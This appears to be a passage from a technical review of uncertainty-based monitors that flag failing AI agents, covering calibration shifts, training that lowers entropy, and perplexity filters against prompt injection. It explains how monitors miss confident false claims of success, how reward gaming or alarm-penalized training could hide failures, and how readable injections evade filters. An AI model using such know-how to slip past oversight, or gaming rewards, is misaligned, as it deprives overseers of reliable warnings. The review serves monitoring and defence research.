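CURA works best on failures in which the agent struggles for a long time. It caught 61% of the 28 failures on tasks involving several applications, but only 22% of the nine in the web browser. It caught none of the three failures in the document editor or the two in the media player. These groups are small, but in the failures CURA missed, the agent usually finished quickly, repeated little and confidently claimed success.

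The CUSUM threshold helps explain the pattern. At the 10% limit, the sum has to reach about 17 to trigger the alarm. If a failing agent's combined score exceeds the allowance by 1 at each step, that takes about 17 steps, and many runs end before then. A lower threshold would catch some of these failures but stop more healthy runs.

Other failures don't show in the agent's behaviour. In one document-editing task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan rested on wrong assumptions about the required style and would have scored 0.29 out of 1. When the researchers supplied the right content, the same agent scored 0.99, and nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs. If the agent was confident in its wrong assumptions, token signals might not have helped either.

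### Acting on the alarm

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether an alarm improves results. They reran 70 of the failed tasks with the looser threshold, which had a 20% false-alarm limit. When the alarm fired, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, examined the run and either wrote a short correction or made the agent plan again. The alarm fired on 38 of the 70 runs, and the agent recovered 23 of the tasks.

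Using the stronger model to plan all 70 tasks from the start also recovered 23, so the alarm matched that result while calling the stronger model on 54% of the runs. However, the two approaches used the stronger model differently, and the study did not test calling it at random moments. Some tasks would also have succeeded on a second attempt without help. Kumar and colleagues estimate that this variation between attempts could account for about 13 of the changed outcomes in each group.

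In addition to the 38 runs, the same threshold raised false alarms on 46 of the 290 successful runs. When the researchers reran these 46 with the stronger model on call, eight failed. Overall, the number of tasks solved rose from 290 to 305, with calls to the stronger model on roughly a quarter of all tasks.

Simply ending a run when the alarm fired saved 28% of the tokens but cut the share of tasks solved from 80.3% to 72.3%. This was at a threshold where the alarm fired on 10% of successful runs.

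## When the deployment differs from the calibration data

An operator calibrates an alarm on past runs, most of them on work the agent already does well. But an agent is most likely to act outside its competence when something changes, and the calibration data then no longer represent what it is doing.

After calibration, the agent commonly gets new tasks, a new model replaces the old one, or someone alters the tools or the harness. Each change can affect a monitor's ranking, direction or threshold. The ranking still works if failures still tend to score higher than successes. If they start to score lower, the direction has reversed and the AUROC falls below 0.5. The threshold is still valid if it gives about the same false-alarm rate and recall as before.

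A threshold can fail even when the ranking is intact. Suppose the entropy of an agent's tool calls averages 0.10 nats in successes and 0.16 in failures, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in both, and the operator sets the threshold at 0.17. A new model then shifts every score by the same amount:

| Shift in all scores | False-alarm rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
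| Up by 0.05 nats | 25% | 91% | 0.92 |
| Down by 0.05 nats | Almost 0% | 2% | 0.92 |

Operators would soon notice the extra false alarms if surprise scores shifted upward from the calibration data. A downward shift is harder to notice because the monitor raises few or no alarms, which operators could easily take as a sign that the agent is acting within its competence.

### New tasks

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a monitor based on text similarity whose calibrated threshold produced more false alarms on new tasks. At that threshold, the monitor fired on none of 192 legitimate replies from each of two models, which would normally imply a false-alarm rate below about 1.6%, at 95% confidence. On legitimate replies to new kinds of request, with source documents in new formats, it fired on 7.8% of replies from one model and 35.9% from the other.

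Token signals can also lose their ranking or direction. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, measured how well several signals separated wrong answers from right ones on sets of mathematics and science problems. Some of the AUROCs were:

| Model | Signal | MATH | GSM8K | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Perplexity | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Mean entropy | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
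| GPT-OSS 20B | Total entropy | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mean entropy | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Total entropy | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

For GPT-OSS, the relation between perplexity and error reversed between two benchmarks. A wrong answer had higher perplexity than a right one 76% of the time on OlympiadBench, which contains hard competition problems, but only 33% of the time on the school arithmetic of GSM8K. An alarm calibrated on the hard problems would tend to flag right answers to the easy ones. Mean entropy did not reverse, and it could differ from perplexity here because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1.

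Total entropy, the sum over all tokens, held up best in both models. It grows with the length of the answer, so it partly measures length, and the link between length and failure can also reverse. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied 660 customer-service runs in which failing agents usually stopped before finishing. Transcript length predicted failure on airline tasks with an AUROC of 0.74, because failing agents worked longer before stopping. On retail tasks the AUROC was 0.46, because failing runs were slightly shorter.

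### A new model

Replacing a model with a larger one from the same family can weaken a signal. On the MATH problems, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found that perplexity had an AUROC of 0.87 for Qwen3 4B but only 0.57 for Qwen3 8B.

Dubey tested how changing the model affects a complete agent monitor. The study covers 2,823 agent runs in 25 datasets, from three agent frameworks and four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Most failures were injected faults, including corrupted documents.

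The main monitor works in four stages:

1. At each step, a program records 43 numbers in three channels. They describe the text of the step, the surprisal of its tokens, and the action, including whether it returned an error.
2. A small network, fitted only to healthy runs, predicts the numbers for the next step.
3. The prediction errors in each channel feed a separate CUSUM.
4. The alarm fires when the highest of the three sums crosses a threshold taken from healthy runs.

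Dubey fitted this monitor to Qwen2.5 7B and applied it unchanged to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and plan for injecting faults. The alarm fired on 75% of healthy runs. A new threshold alone would not have helped, because the AUROC was 0.527, close to chance. One likely reason is that the score measures distance from normal Qwen behaviour, and Llama's runs were far from it whether they succeeded or not. After Dubey refitted the monitor to healthy Llama runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885, so the failures were detectable and the problem was the old model of healthy behaviour.

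Switching from Qwen2.5 7B to the 3B version also reduced the ranking to chance. In that case, refitting raised the AUROC only to 0.556, so the smaller model's failures may simply have been hard to detect.

Changing the sampling temperature can cause similar trouble. Dubey ran 30 tasks at a temperature of 0.9 without injecting faults, and 11 failed. Monitors that kept their earlier calibration had AUROCs between 0.31 and 0.42, which suggests they tended to rate failed runs as less suspicious than healthy ones. With so few runs, chance could also explain this result. Even a monitor calibrated at the same temperature raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs.

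These results are weak evidence about token surprisal, because the monitor hardly depended on it. In the four datasets with recorded surprisal, removing it changed the AUROC by 0.000 and recall by 0.002. The text and action channels may transfer better or worse than token signals would.

### New tools and harnesses

*AlphaDiana* tested the same model in different harnesses. Gemma-4-31B answered questions that combine text and images, first without a harness and then in three open-source ones. The relation between entropy and correctness depended on the setting:

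- Without a harness, and in OpenCode, many wrong trajectories were long and had low entropy.
- In OpenClaw, right and wrong trajectories largely overlapped.
- In ZeroClaw, wrong trajectories had higher entropy on average than right ones.

An alarm on high entropy would thus tend to flag failures in ZeroClaw, be of little use in OpenClaw and miss the long, low-entropy failures in OpenCode. Within OpenCode, the relation also changed with the number of tool calls. Wrong trajectories had higher entropy than right ones at moderate numbers of calls, with a peak near four, but right ones had higher entropy at six or more. The study plots averages and spread without giving AUROCs, so the strength of these relations is unclear.

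A harness also changes which tasks the agent can do. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, each harness let Qwen3.5-27B solve 8 to 13 questions that it missed without a harness, but made it fail 18 to 36 that it had solved. Calibration data from one harness can therefore contain different failures from another's, as well as different scores.

A change in the text an agent receives from others can also weaken a monitor. Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o, which simulated the customer, with a local open model. The AUROC of a monitor that compared the text of each run with successful runs fell from 0.805 to 0.547. A monitor that made the same comparison with the agent's internal activations went from 0.781 to 0.810. The activations came from just before each action, after the agent had read the customer's words.

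A monitor can also still tend to rank failed trajectories above successful ones when its alarm is almost useless. Dubey tested the same kind of monitor on 1,882 trajectories, 771 of them failures, from AFTraj-2K, an outside benchmark built with other agents and frameworks. The AUROC was 0.745, but with false alarms limited to 5%, the alarm caught only 4.8% of failures, about as many as random alarms at that rate would catch.

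Much of this loss occurred because the failures were short, which gave CUSUM little time to detect them. The alarm caught none of the 61% of failed trajectories that ended within three steps of going wrong. It caught about 27 (51%) of the 53 failures that lasted at least nine steps, out of 37 caught in total. On ATBench, a second outside benchmark with labels for unsafe behaviour, the AUROC was similar at 0.779, but recall was 31%, ranging from 51% for actions with excessive privileges to 4% for inaccurate information.

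### Estimating the accuracy of a whole domain

Entropy signals can be useful on new tasks without identifying individual failures. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used them mainly to estimate what share of a model's answers in a new domain are right. A small classifier converts statistics about the entropy of each answer into a probability $\hat P(x_i)$ that the answer is right. The estimate for a domain $D$ with $n$ answers is the average:

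$$\hat A(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat P(x_i)$$

An average is easier to estimate because errors on individual answers can cancel. Suppose 80% of the answers in a domain are right and the classifier gives every answer a probability of 0.8. Its AUROC is only 0.5, but its estimate of the domain's accuracy is correct. More generally, each prediction differs from the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, by a shared bias $b$ and some noise $\varepsilon_i$:

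$$\hat A(D) - A(D) = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i$$

In the example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 for one answer and about 0.013 for the average of 1,000 answers. Averaging does not reduce the bias $b$, so the classifier still has to be calibrated for the new domain.

The researchers trained such classifiers on GSM8K and OlympiadBench for nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, using the 20 most likely tokens at each position. They then used the classifiers to estimate the models' accuracy on eight other sets of problems. The average error ranged from 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini to 15 for GPT-OSS 20B. A classifier's AUROC on individual answers explained less than 10% of the variation in these errors.

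The choice of training problems mattered more than the type of classifier. GSM8K and OlympiadBench, one easy set and one hard, were the best pair, with a median error of 8.7 points in a broader comparison. The worst pair was two hard sets on which the models answered only about 14% of problems correctly, and its error was 25.9 points. An operator should therefore calibrate on tasks that range from easy to hard, because a set with few successes contains few examples of low-entropy success.

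The estimates were less reliable for open-ended chat. For this test, the researchers trained on another model's quality ratings and predicted the average rating for each of 11 conversation categories. The predictions correlated strongly with the ratings for four models (0.79 to 0.91), but the correlations for the other five were not statistically significant.

An operator could use such an estimate to require closer review of a whole class of tasks. The estimate wouldn't stop a particular bad command, because that requires distinguishing between cases within the class.

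### Handing control to an expert

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) tested uncertainty signals as rules for asking for help in changed environments. In its benchmark, YRC-Bench, a "novice" trained on one set of tasks must work on altered versions, and at each step a rule decides whether the novice or an expert acts. The novices are small networks that choose moves in games and robot tasks, not language models, but their outputs allow the same scores, including maximum probability, the gap between the top two options, entropy and energy.

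The 19 environments are three grid mazes, 11 video games and five tasks for a robot arm. The altered versions have larger grids, harder levels or objects with new shapes and colours. A rule's score is the task reward minus a penalty for each step the expert takes, and the researchers combined results over several penalty sizes.

Setting a threshold is difficult because the designer has no access to the altered tasks or the expert. The researchers therefore simulated the change by training a weaker novice and using the original novice as its expert. They then chose the threshold that worked best for this pair on the original tasks.

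None of the 23 methods was the best in more than three environments. Calling the expert at random, with a probability chosen by the same procedure, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Win counts understate how well the logit-based thresholds did, because five similar versions competed with each other. As a group, these thresholds did significantly better than Deep SVDD, a method that detects unfamiliar inputs, in 10 of the 19 environments. But the researchers used Deep SVDD with its default settings, so a tuned version might have done better.

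Choosing the threshold with access to the real expert and the altered tasks made little difference in most environments, so the choice of threshold was not the main weakness. A policy trained directly on those tasks did much better than the existing rules in 10 of the 19 environments. These policies usually worked best when they received the raw view of the environment as well as, or instead of, the novice's internal features and action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a novice trained only to act alone doesn't acquire uncertainty information that is easy to extract.

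### Checks that need no calibration

Some failures can be found by comparing an agent's claims with the record of its run, which requires no model of normal behaviour. Dubey wrote one program that recalculates a stated total from the tool results the agent received, and another that confirms the agent made every call the task required. On the same runs, they did much better than the behavioural monitor:

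| Temperature | Recall of total check | Recall with both checks | False alarms of checks | Recall of monitor | False alarms of monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 96% | 0 of 63 | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| 0.9 | 65% | 96% | 0 of 38 | 40% | 6 of 38 |

Dubey had designed the checks after examining failures from the runs at 0.2, so those results could be too favourable. On 120 later runs, with the checks unchanged, the two together caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms on 64 successes. By the rule for clean runs, 64 successes without a false alarm are enough to certify a false-alarm rate below 5%, but not below 1%. On Llama 3.1 8B, again without adjustment, the checks caught all 110 failures and flagged none of the 10 successes.

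Another check tests whether each tool result has a form that the tool can return, so it can raise an alarm in the middle of a run. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and 46% of runs with corrupted context, almost always within one step of the corruption.

Such checks work only where a program can tell what counts as consistent. A wrong but plausible number from a tool will pass them. In the build-repair example, a program could test whether the guessed release number appears in any file or message the agent has read. Dubey used a similar test for amounts of money, and it caught about half of the 11 cases in which Dubey provoked agents into inventing figures.

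Dubey then used the checks to repair failures. For each of 55 wrong runs, a program returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and let it continue. A plain retry corrected 16% of the runs. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving the right value, corrected 45%. Giving it the details of the error, which often included the correct total, corrected 36%. After adjustment for multiple comparisons, only the message that named the failed check was clearly better than a plain retry.

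Across all 120 runs in this test, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. The checks had flagged no correct runs, so none of those got worse. Repairs triggered by the behavioural monitor were less useful in a small test of 25 runs. Retrying fixed four of five cases in which the agent drifted from its goal, but it did not fix loops or broken tools, since a broken tool returns the same bad result on the second attempt.

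### Adapting the monitor

The most direct response to a change is to recalibrate. Dubey's monitor takes only 1.7 seconds to refit, so most of the work is collecting confirmed successes under the new conditions. Certifying a false-alarm rate below 10% takes at least 29 of them, and the monitor's reliability is unknown until then. The operator also has to know that something has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a cheap test for unannounced changes to a model. The test requests a single token and compares average log-probabilities over time, so it can't be used with providers that withhold log-probabilities.

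Recalibrating a monitor requires successful runs, so it is harder when the agent is far outside its competence and rarely succeeds. In Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service test, only 64 of the 660 runs succeeded. The successes came from Llama 3.1, the only model family that succeeded often enough on these tasks to calibrate a monitor.

Another option is to transfer a simple calibrator without refitting it, since a model with few parameters is less able to learn quirks of its training tasks. In Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's tests, a single threshold on the highest token entropy estimated accuracy in new domains with a median error of 8 points, compared with 13 for a classifier that used ten statistics. But even a simple calibrator needs similar data. Zhang and colleagues found that Holistic Trajectory Calibration transferred well between two sets of factual questions with similar feature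 distributions, but poorly from multiple-choice questions to open-ended mathematics. Grotov and Malykh's draft model also lost accuracy when it had seen only another agent's text.

Transfer also requires the signal to keep its direction, which an operator can check only with labelled examples of both outcomes. With 20 failures and 20 successes, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.09. A sample of this size is enough to distinguish a useful signal with an AUROC of 0.75 from chance, but not a signal with an AUROC of 0.6.

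A guarantee on false alarms normally covers only conditions like those in the calibration data. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied a robot monitor's threshold unchanged to altered tasks, but its guarantee covered only successful runs under the original conditions. *ConfGuard* (2026) used simulation to test a monitor for machine-maintenance agents under a shift in conditions. It calibrated the monitor for at most 5% false alarms on machines that ran smoothly, then applied it to machines that switched between operating regimes. False alarms averaged 4.0% but reached 6.1% in one repetition, which the guarantee did not rule out.

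Statisticians can extend a guarantee to a known change in the mix of tasks by weighting the calibration runs. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a type of task in the calibration data and $q(x)$ its probability in deployment, each run gets the weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Suppose 90 of 100 successful calibration runs involve web tasks and 10 involve databases, and an alarm fires on 2% of the web runs and 20% of the database runs. Its overall false-alarm rate is 3.8%. If deployment has equal numbers of each type, each web run gets a weight of about 0.56 and each database run a weight of 5, and the weighted rate is 11%. The operator can then choose a stricter threshold. But the ten database runs count for half of the estimate, which makes it about as uncertain as one from 36 equally weighted runs. The method also requires runs of each type to behave as they did in calibration, and it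 fails for types that are missing from the calibration data, because $p(x)$ is zero for them.

A different approach adjusts the threshold $b$ after every healthy run:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \eta\,(a_t - \alpha)$$

Here $a_t$ is 1 if the run set off a false alarm and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target rate and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5%, one false alarm raises the threshold by as much as 19 runs without one lower it. If scores stay within a fixed range, the rule keeps the long-run false-alarm rate close to the target even if conditions keep changing. The rule requires the operator to find out whether each run succeeded, including those without an alarm. But if unfamiliar conditions cause more false alarms, the threshold rises, and the monitor catches fewer failures just as the agent enters work it may not be able to do.

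## Optimization that lowers surprise

New tasks, models and tools change a monitor's scores by accident, but training and attacks affect them more directly. Developers train models in ways that make them more certain of what they write, even when it is wrong. Attackers write inputs that look ordinary so that a monitor of incoming text won't flag them. Training changes an agent's surprise at its own output, while attackers target a model's surprise at what it reads, so results about one may not hold for the other.

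### How rewards concentrate probability

In its first stage of training, a model does best by matching its probabilities to observed frequencies. If one word follows a phrase 70% of the time and another 30%, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give the lowest average surprisal. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if not.

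This reward has a different optimum. *SanSi* (2026), which presents a model that chooses among fixed options, points out that the expected reward is the probability the model gives to the right option, so it is highest when all the probability is on one option. Suppose a model can tell only that option A is right in 70% of similar cases and option B in the other 30%. Choosing A 70% of the time and B 30% earns 0.58 on average, while always choosing A earns 0.7. Training therefore pushes the entropy from 0.61 nats towards zero, although the model has learned nothing more about which option is right.

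A common algorithm for this training, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, for example 16.
2. A program checks the answers. Suppose that 12 are right.
3. The algorithm gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here the advantage is 0.58 for a right answer and −1.73 for a wrong one.
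4. The algorithm then adjusts the model so that tokens in right answers become more probable and tokens in wrong answers less probable.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, derived what this does at a single position. In a simplified form, an answer with advantage $A$ changes the logit of a token with probability $\pi_v$ in proportion to:

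$$\Delta z_v \propto \begin{cases} (1-\pi_v)\,A & \text{if the answer contains token } v \text{ at this position} \\ -\pi_v\,A & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a right answer uses the first, the first token's logit rises by 0.3$A$ and the others fall by 0.2$A$ and 0.1$A$. Likely tokens appear in most of the sampled answers, so they receive most of the increases.

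This alone would not lower entropy, because an unlikely token gets a larger push when the model writes it. If the choice of token didn't affect the reward, the pushes would cancel on average. Entropy falls when the likely tokens also tend to lead to right answers, which is common in a model that already solves many of its problems. When an unlikely token works better, entropy can rise at first and then fall as that token becomes the most likely one.

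To test how rewarded tokens affect entropy, Jin and colleagues trained one model only on tokens with positive or zero advantages and another only on tokens with negative or zero advantages. The first model's mean entropy ended at 0.015 and the second's at 0.884.

In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced the loss of entropy to tokens in right answers that the model already predicts with near certainty. Training raises the probability of each such token only slightly, but a long solution can contain thousands of them. When the researchers excluded from training every token in a right answer that already had a probability of at least 0.99, entropy rose during training in three Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. It gradually fell when they trained on all tokens.

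### Confidence in right and wrong answers

To see how training affects calibration, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and compared the mean log-probability of its right and wrong answers. Before training, right answers generally had higher probabilities than wrong ones. Training raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them. These effects were stronger in runs that lost more entropy.

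The smaller gap still carries some information about which answers are right. It may carry as much as before, because separating right answers from wrong ones also depends on how widely the scores vary. If the gap and the spread both halved, the two groups would overlap as much as before and the AUROC would not change. Jin and colleagues describe the result as poorer discrimination, but they compare distributions of log-probabilities and do not report an AUROC. In either case, a fixed threshold would miss more wrong answers, because wrong answers now have the probabilities that right answers used to have.

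The level of entropy after training depended heavily on technical settings. The model began with a mean entropy of about 0.37 and solved 20.4% of problems in five mathematics benchmarks. Some of the runs ended as follows:

| Training run | Final mean entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one update per batch of answers | 0.118 | 44.1% |
| Standard, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% |
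| Higher cap on how much a token's probability can rise | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| Extra reward for entropy when it falls below its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4% |

The highest entropy in the table is 30 times the lowest, but the accuracies are within 1.5 percentage points of each other. A monitor that treated low entropy as a sign of competence would rate the second model far above the third, although they are about equally accurate. These runs also show that developers can improve a model while preserving its entropy. Du and colleagues reached the same conclusion. They kept entropy stable by leaving out mastered tokens only when an answer's entropy fell below a target.

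Narrow training data lowered entropy further. Training on 616 problems chosen from a few clusters of similar ones gave a final entropy of 0.024, compared with 0.118 for the full set, with about the same accuracy. An agent trained on a narrow range of tasks may therefore have very low entropy for reasons that have little to do with how well it performs them.

Jin and colleagues found that training also lowered a model's entropy on the text of its prompts, and that the drop was larger for competition mathematics than for instruction-following tasks unlike the training data. Unfamiliar prompts might therefore stand out more after training. But the correlation between a prompt's entropy and the model's accuracy on it averaged only 0.07 across three sets of mathematics problems, so prompt entropy would be of little use for predicting failure.

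All of this training used mathematics problems with a single answer, and training on multi-step agent tasks could behave differently. However, a practitioner's account, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30 of training, which suggests that agents can lose entropy quickly too.

### When the signal becomes a training target

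In ordinary RLVR, the loss of entropy is a side effect. ERR+, the method of Jiang and colleagues, makes a token signal part of the reward. Their observation that entropy falls more sharply in right solutions than in wrong ones could serve as the basis for a monitor, but they used it for training. The reward in the first phase is:

$$R = \begin{cases} \min(1 + 0.3\,\mathrm{ERR},\; 1.5) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0.1 & \text{if it is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if the program cannot read an answer} \end{cases}$$

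ERR is the length-adjusted sum of the falls in entropy. A second phase replaces this bonus with one for solutions shorter than others to the same problem. The effects on a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, tested on school arithmetic problems, were:

| Stage | Accuracy | Mean entropy (nats) | Large drops per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.6% | 0.58 | 6.5 |
| After rewarding drops | 88.1% | 0.49 | 12.8 |
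| After also rewarding brevity | 88.6% | 0.52 | 14.2 |

A large drop is a fall of more than 0.5 nats from one token to the next. Suppose an operator had calibrated an alarm on the original model to fire when a solution had fewer than five such drops per 100 tokens. After the first phase, the average solution had nearly twice as many drops, so the alarm would probably fire much less often. Accuracy rose by only 3.5 percentage points, too little to justify a large fall in alarms.

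A new threshold could still work if wrong solutions continued to have fewer drops than right ones, but Jiang and colleagues do not report whether they did. Only right answers earned the bonus, but the way of writing it rewarded will probably spread to wrong ones too, because the same weights produce both and the model writes its solution before the program checks it. Measuring the AUROC of the drop score on the same problems before and after training would show whether the score still separates right solutions from wrong ones.

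Jiang and colleagues checked whether the model had learned to game the reward by repeatedly raising its entropy and then letting it fall. They expected gaming to increase both the ratio of total rises to total falls and the number of times entropy changed direction. The ratio stayed near 1, and the changes of direction fell from about 1,013 per solution under standard GRPO to 683 after the first phase and 610 after the second.

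Neither number is good evidence. The total rise in entropy minus the total fall must equal the final entropy minus the initial entropy, which is a few nats at most. The totals are hundreds of nats, so their ratio will be close to 1 whether or not the model games the reward. The solutions also became shorter, from about 2,281 tokens to 1,612 and then 1,324, while the rate of direction changes per token stayed almost constant (0.44, 0.42 and 0.46).

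Another test better supports the idea that the drops mark real progress. The researchers took correct solutions, cut out long stretches without a large drop, and had the model finish from what was left. It still reached the correct answer in 72.4% of cases before training and 84.3% after the first phase. The drops may therefore have become a better guide to the structure of correct solutions, even if they became less useful for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

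### Rewards for certainty without an answer key

ERR+ still needs a program that knows the right answer. Other methods do without one and reward the model for being certain. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes rewards based on low entropy and on self-certainty, the average distance of the next-token distribution $p_t$ from a uniform distribution $U$:

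$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} D(U \,\|\, p_t)$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. These rewards can improve accuracy at first, because a model's more certain answers are more often right. The survey cautions that these results do not show that low entropy guarantees correct reasoning.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) compared two ways of using self-certainty in training. Maximizing self-certainty directly raised accuracy at first, but the model then collapsed, having inflated its certainty without getting better at the task. Training was stable when self-certainty was used only to weight answers relative to each other. A relative score does not reward the model for becoming more certain about every answer at once.

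The relative score may only delay the problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that rewards of this family eventually led to collapse however the researchers tuned the training. In a comparison of five rewards on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, the type of collapse depended on the reward:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1.
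- Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict.
- Rewarding self-certainty or agreement with the majority of sampled answers caused a slower decline, with no collapse during one pass through the training data.

A monitor that flags high surprise would rate the short, confident answers and the repetitive ones as safe, so the operator would see fewer alarms as the model got worse.

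*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes the same pattern in training where a model rewards itself. The self-assessed reward keeps rising while true accuracy falls, and in the extreme case the model gives the same answer to every problem. Sharpening a model's predictions helps on problems where its most common answer is right and hurts where that answer is wrong, but learning on one problem also affects the others. Removing the part of the update that the problems shared eliminated the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The collapse was worse with larger training sets and with models that started with higher entropy, while models that were confident from the start never collapsed.

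These methods were designed to improve reasoning, but a developer could create the same pressure by penalizing an agent during training each time its monitor raises an alarm. The agent could then avoid penalties either by failing less often or by producing less surprising tokens when it fails. Choosing the version of an agent that raises the fewest alarms applies the same pressure more weakly. To avoid both, a developer can keep the monitor's score out of training and compare versions by their confirmed failures.

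### Rewards for calibration

Training can also reward a model for stating how likely it is to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, and proposes a reward, called RLCR, that improves it. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

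The squared term, known as the Brier score, makes the average reward highest when the model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the model gets an average reward of 0.49 for stating 0.7 and 0.40 for stating 1.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the choice of penalty matters. A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence, but it has no upper limit, so a model can score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence near zero. With a 50% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns 0.5 minus an average penalty of 0.69, or −0.19, while a deliberate error earns 0. Under the Brier score, an honest attempt with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average, which is never less than the 0 earned by a deliberate error.

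Rewarding accuracy and calibration together can involve a trade-off. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) varied the weight of the Brier score and found no consistent improvement in both. It proposes the weaker goal of giving higher confidence to partial solutions that are more likely to succeed, which is the ranking a tripwire needs.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) instead computes separate advantages for the reasoning and the stated confidence, so that a reward for one does not interfere with the other. The confidence target depends partly on the share of right answers in the group. If 12 of 16 answers are right, that share is 0.75, which is a steadier target than the 1 or 0 from a single answer. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence the model expresses both during its reasoning and in its answer.

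All four methods train the confidence that a model states. Improving it does not necessarily make surprisal or entropy more reliable, because a model could write "70% confident" with near-zero entropy at every token.

*SanSi* comes closer to calibrating the probabilities themselves. Its reward is 1 if the chosen option is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave that option. Suppose A is right 70% of the time, B is right otherwise, and the model gives A a probability of $p$. Choosing A gives an average reward of $0.7-p$, and choosing B gives $0.3-(1-p)$. The two are equal when $p$ is 0.7, so on average training stops changing $p$ there. In three repetitions, this reward gave calibration errors of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for ordinary supervised training, with similar accuracy. However, the model in *SanSi* chooses from a fixed list.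 An agent can express the same action in many token sequences, which makes the action's probability much harder to compute and calibrate.

Someone who tampers with a model's training can also change how well calibrated its uncertainty is. An operator who downloads open weights from an unknown source should therefore test the monitor on tasks with known outcomes before relying on it.

### Perplexity filters and readable attacks

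An outsider usually can't change a model's training but can often add text to its input. A perplexity filter tries to catch malicious text by its high perplexity. The plain version compares the perplexity of the whole text with a threshold, and the windowed version does the same for each short chunk.

The filter worked well in early tests. By 2023, researchers had found that an automated search could produce strings of about 20 tokens, mostly gibberish, that made models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set the threshold at the highest perplexity found among harmful requests without such strings. On five models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, the plain filter caught at least 99% of the attacks, and the windowed filter, using ten-token chunks, caught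 essentially all of them. The plain and windowed filters also flagged about 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions, respectively.

Jain and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the filter and tried to keep perplexity low. With the search methods of the time, these attackers had difficulty producing text that both worked and looked ordinary. The researchers attributed this to weak search methods and left open whether better ones would get past the filter.

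Agents made the problem more serious because they read text from strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested defences against this, including a perplexity filter on the retrieved text. The tests used three automated attacks, one that produced unreadable text and two that produced readable sentences.

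At a false-alarm rate of 1% on harmless emails, the filter caught about 69% of the unreadable attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro and none of the readable ones. On the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, it caught 75% of the unreadable attacks with no false alarms. A window of 20 tokens gave the best results in the team's data, catching 81% with no false alarms and 90.5% at the 1% rate. On Gemini 2.0, the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time despite the filter.

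Shi and colleagues also warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit all topics. This is a particular problem for a coding agent, because much of what it reads is text of this kind. The false-alarm rates above come from emails and may not apply to compiler output.

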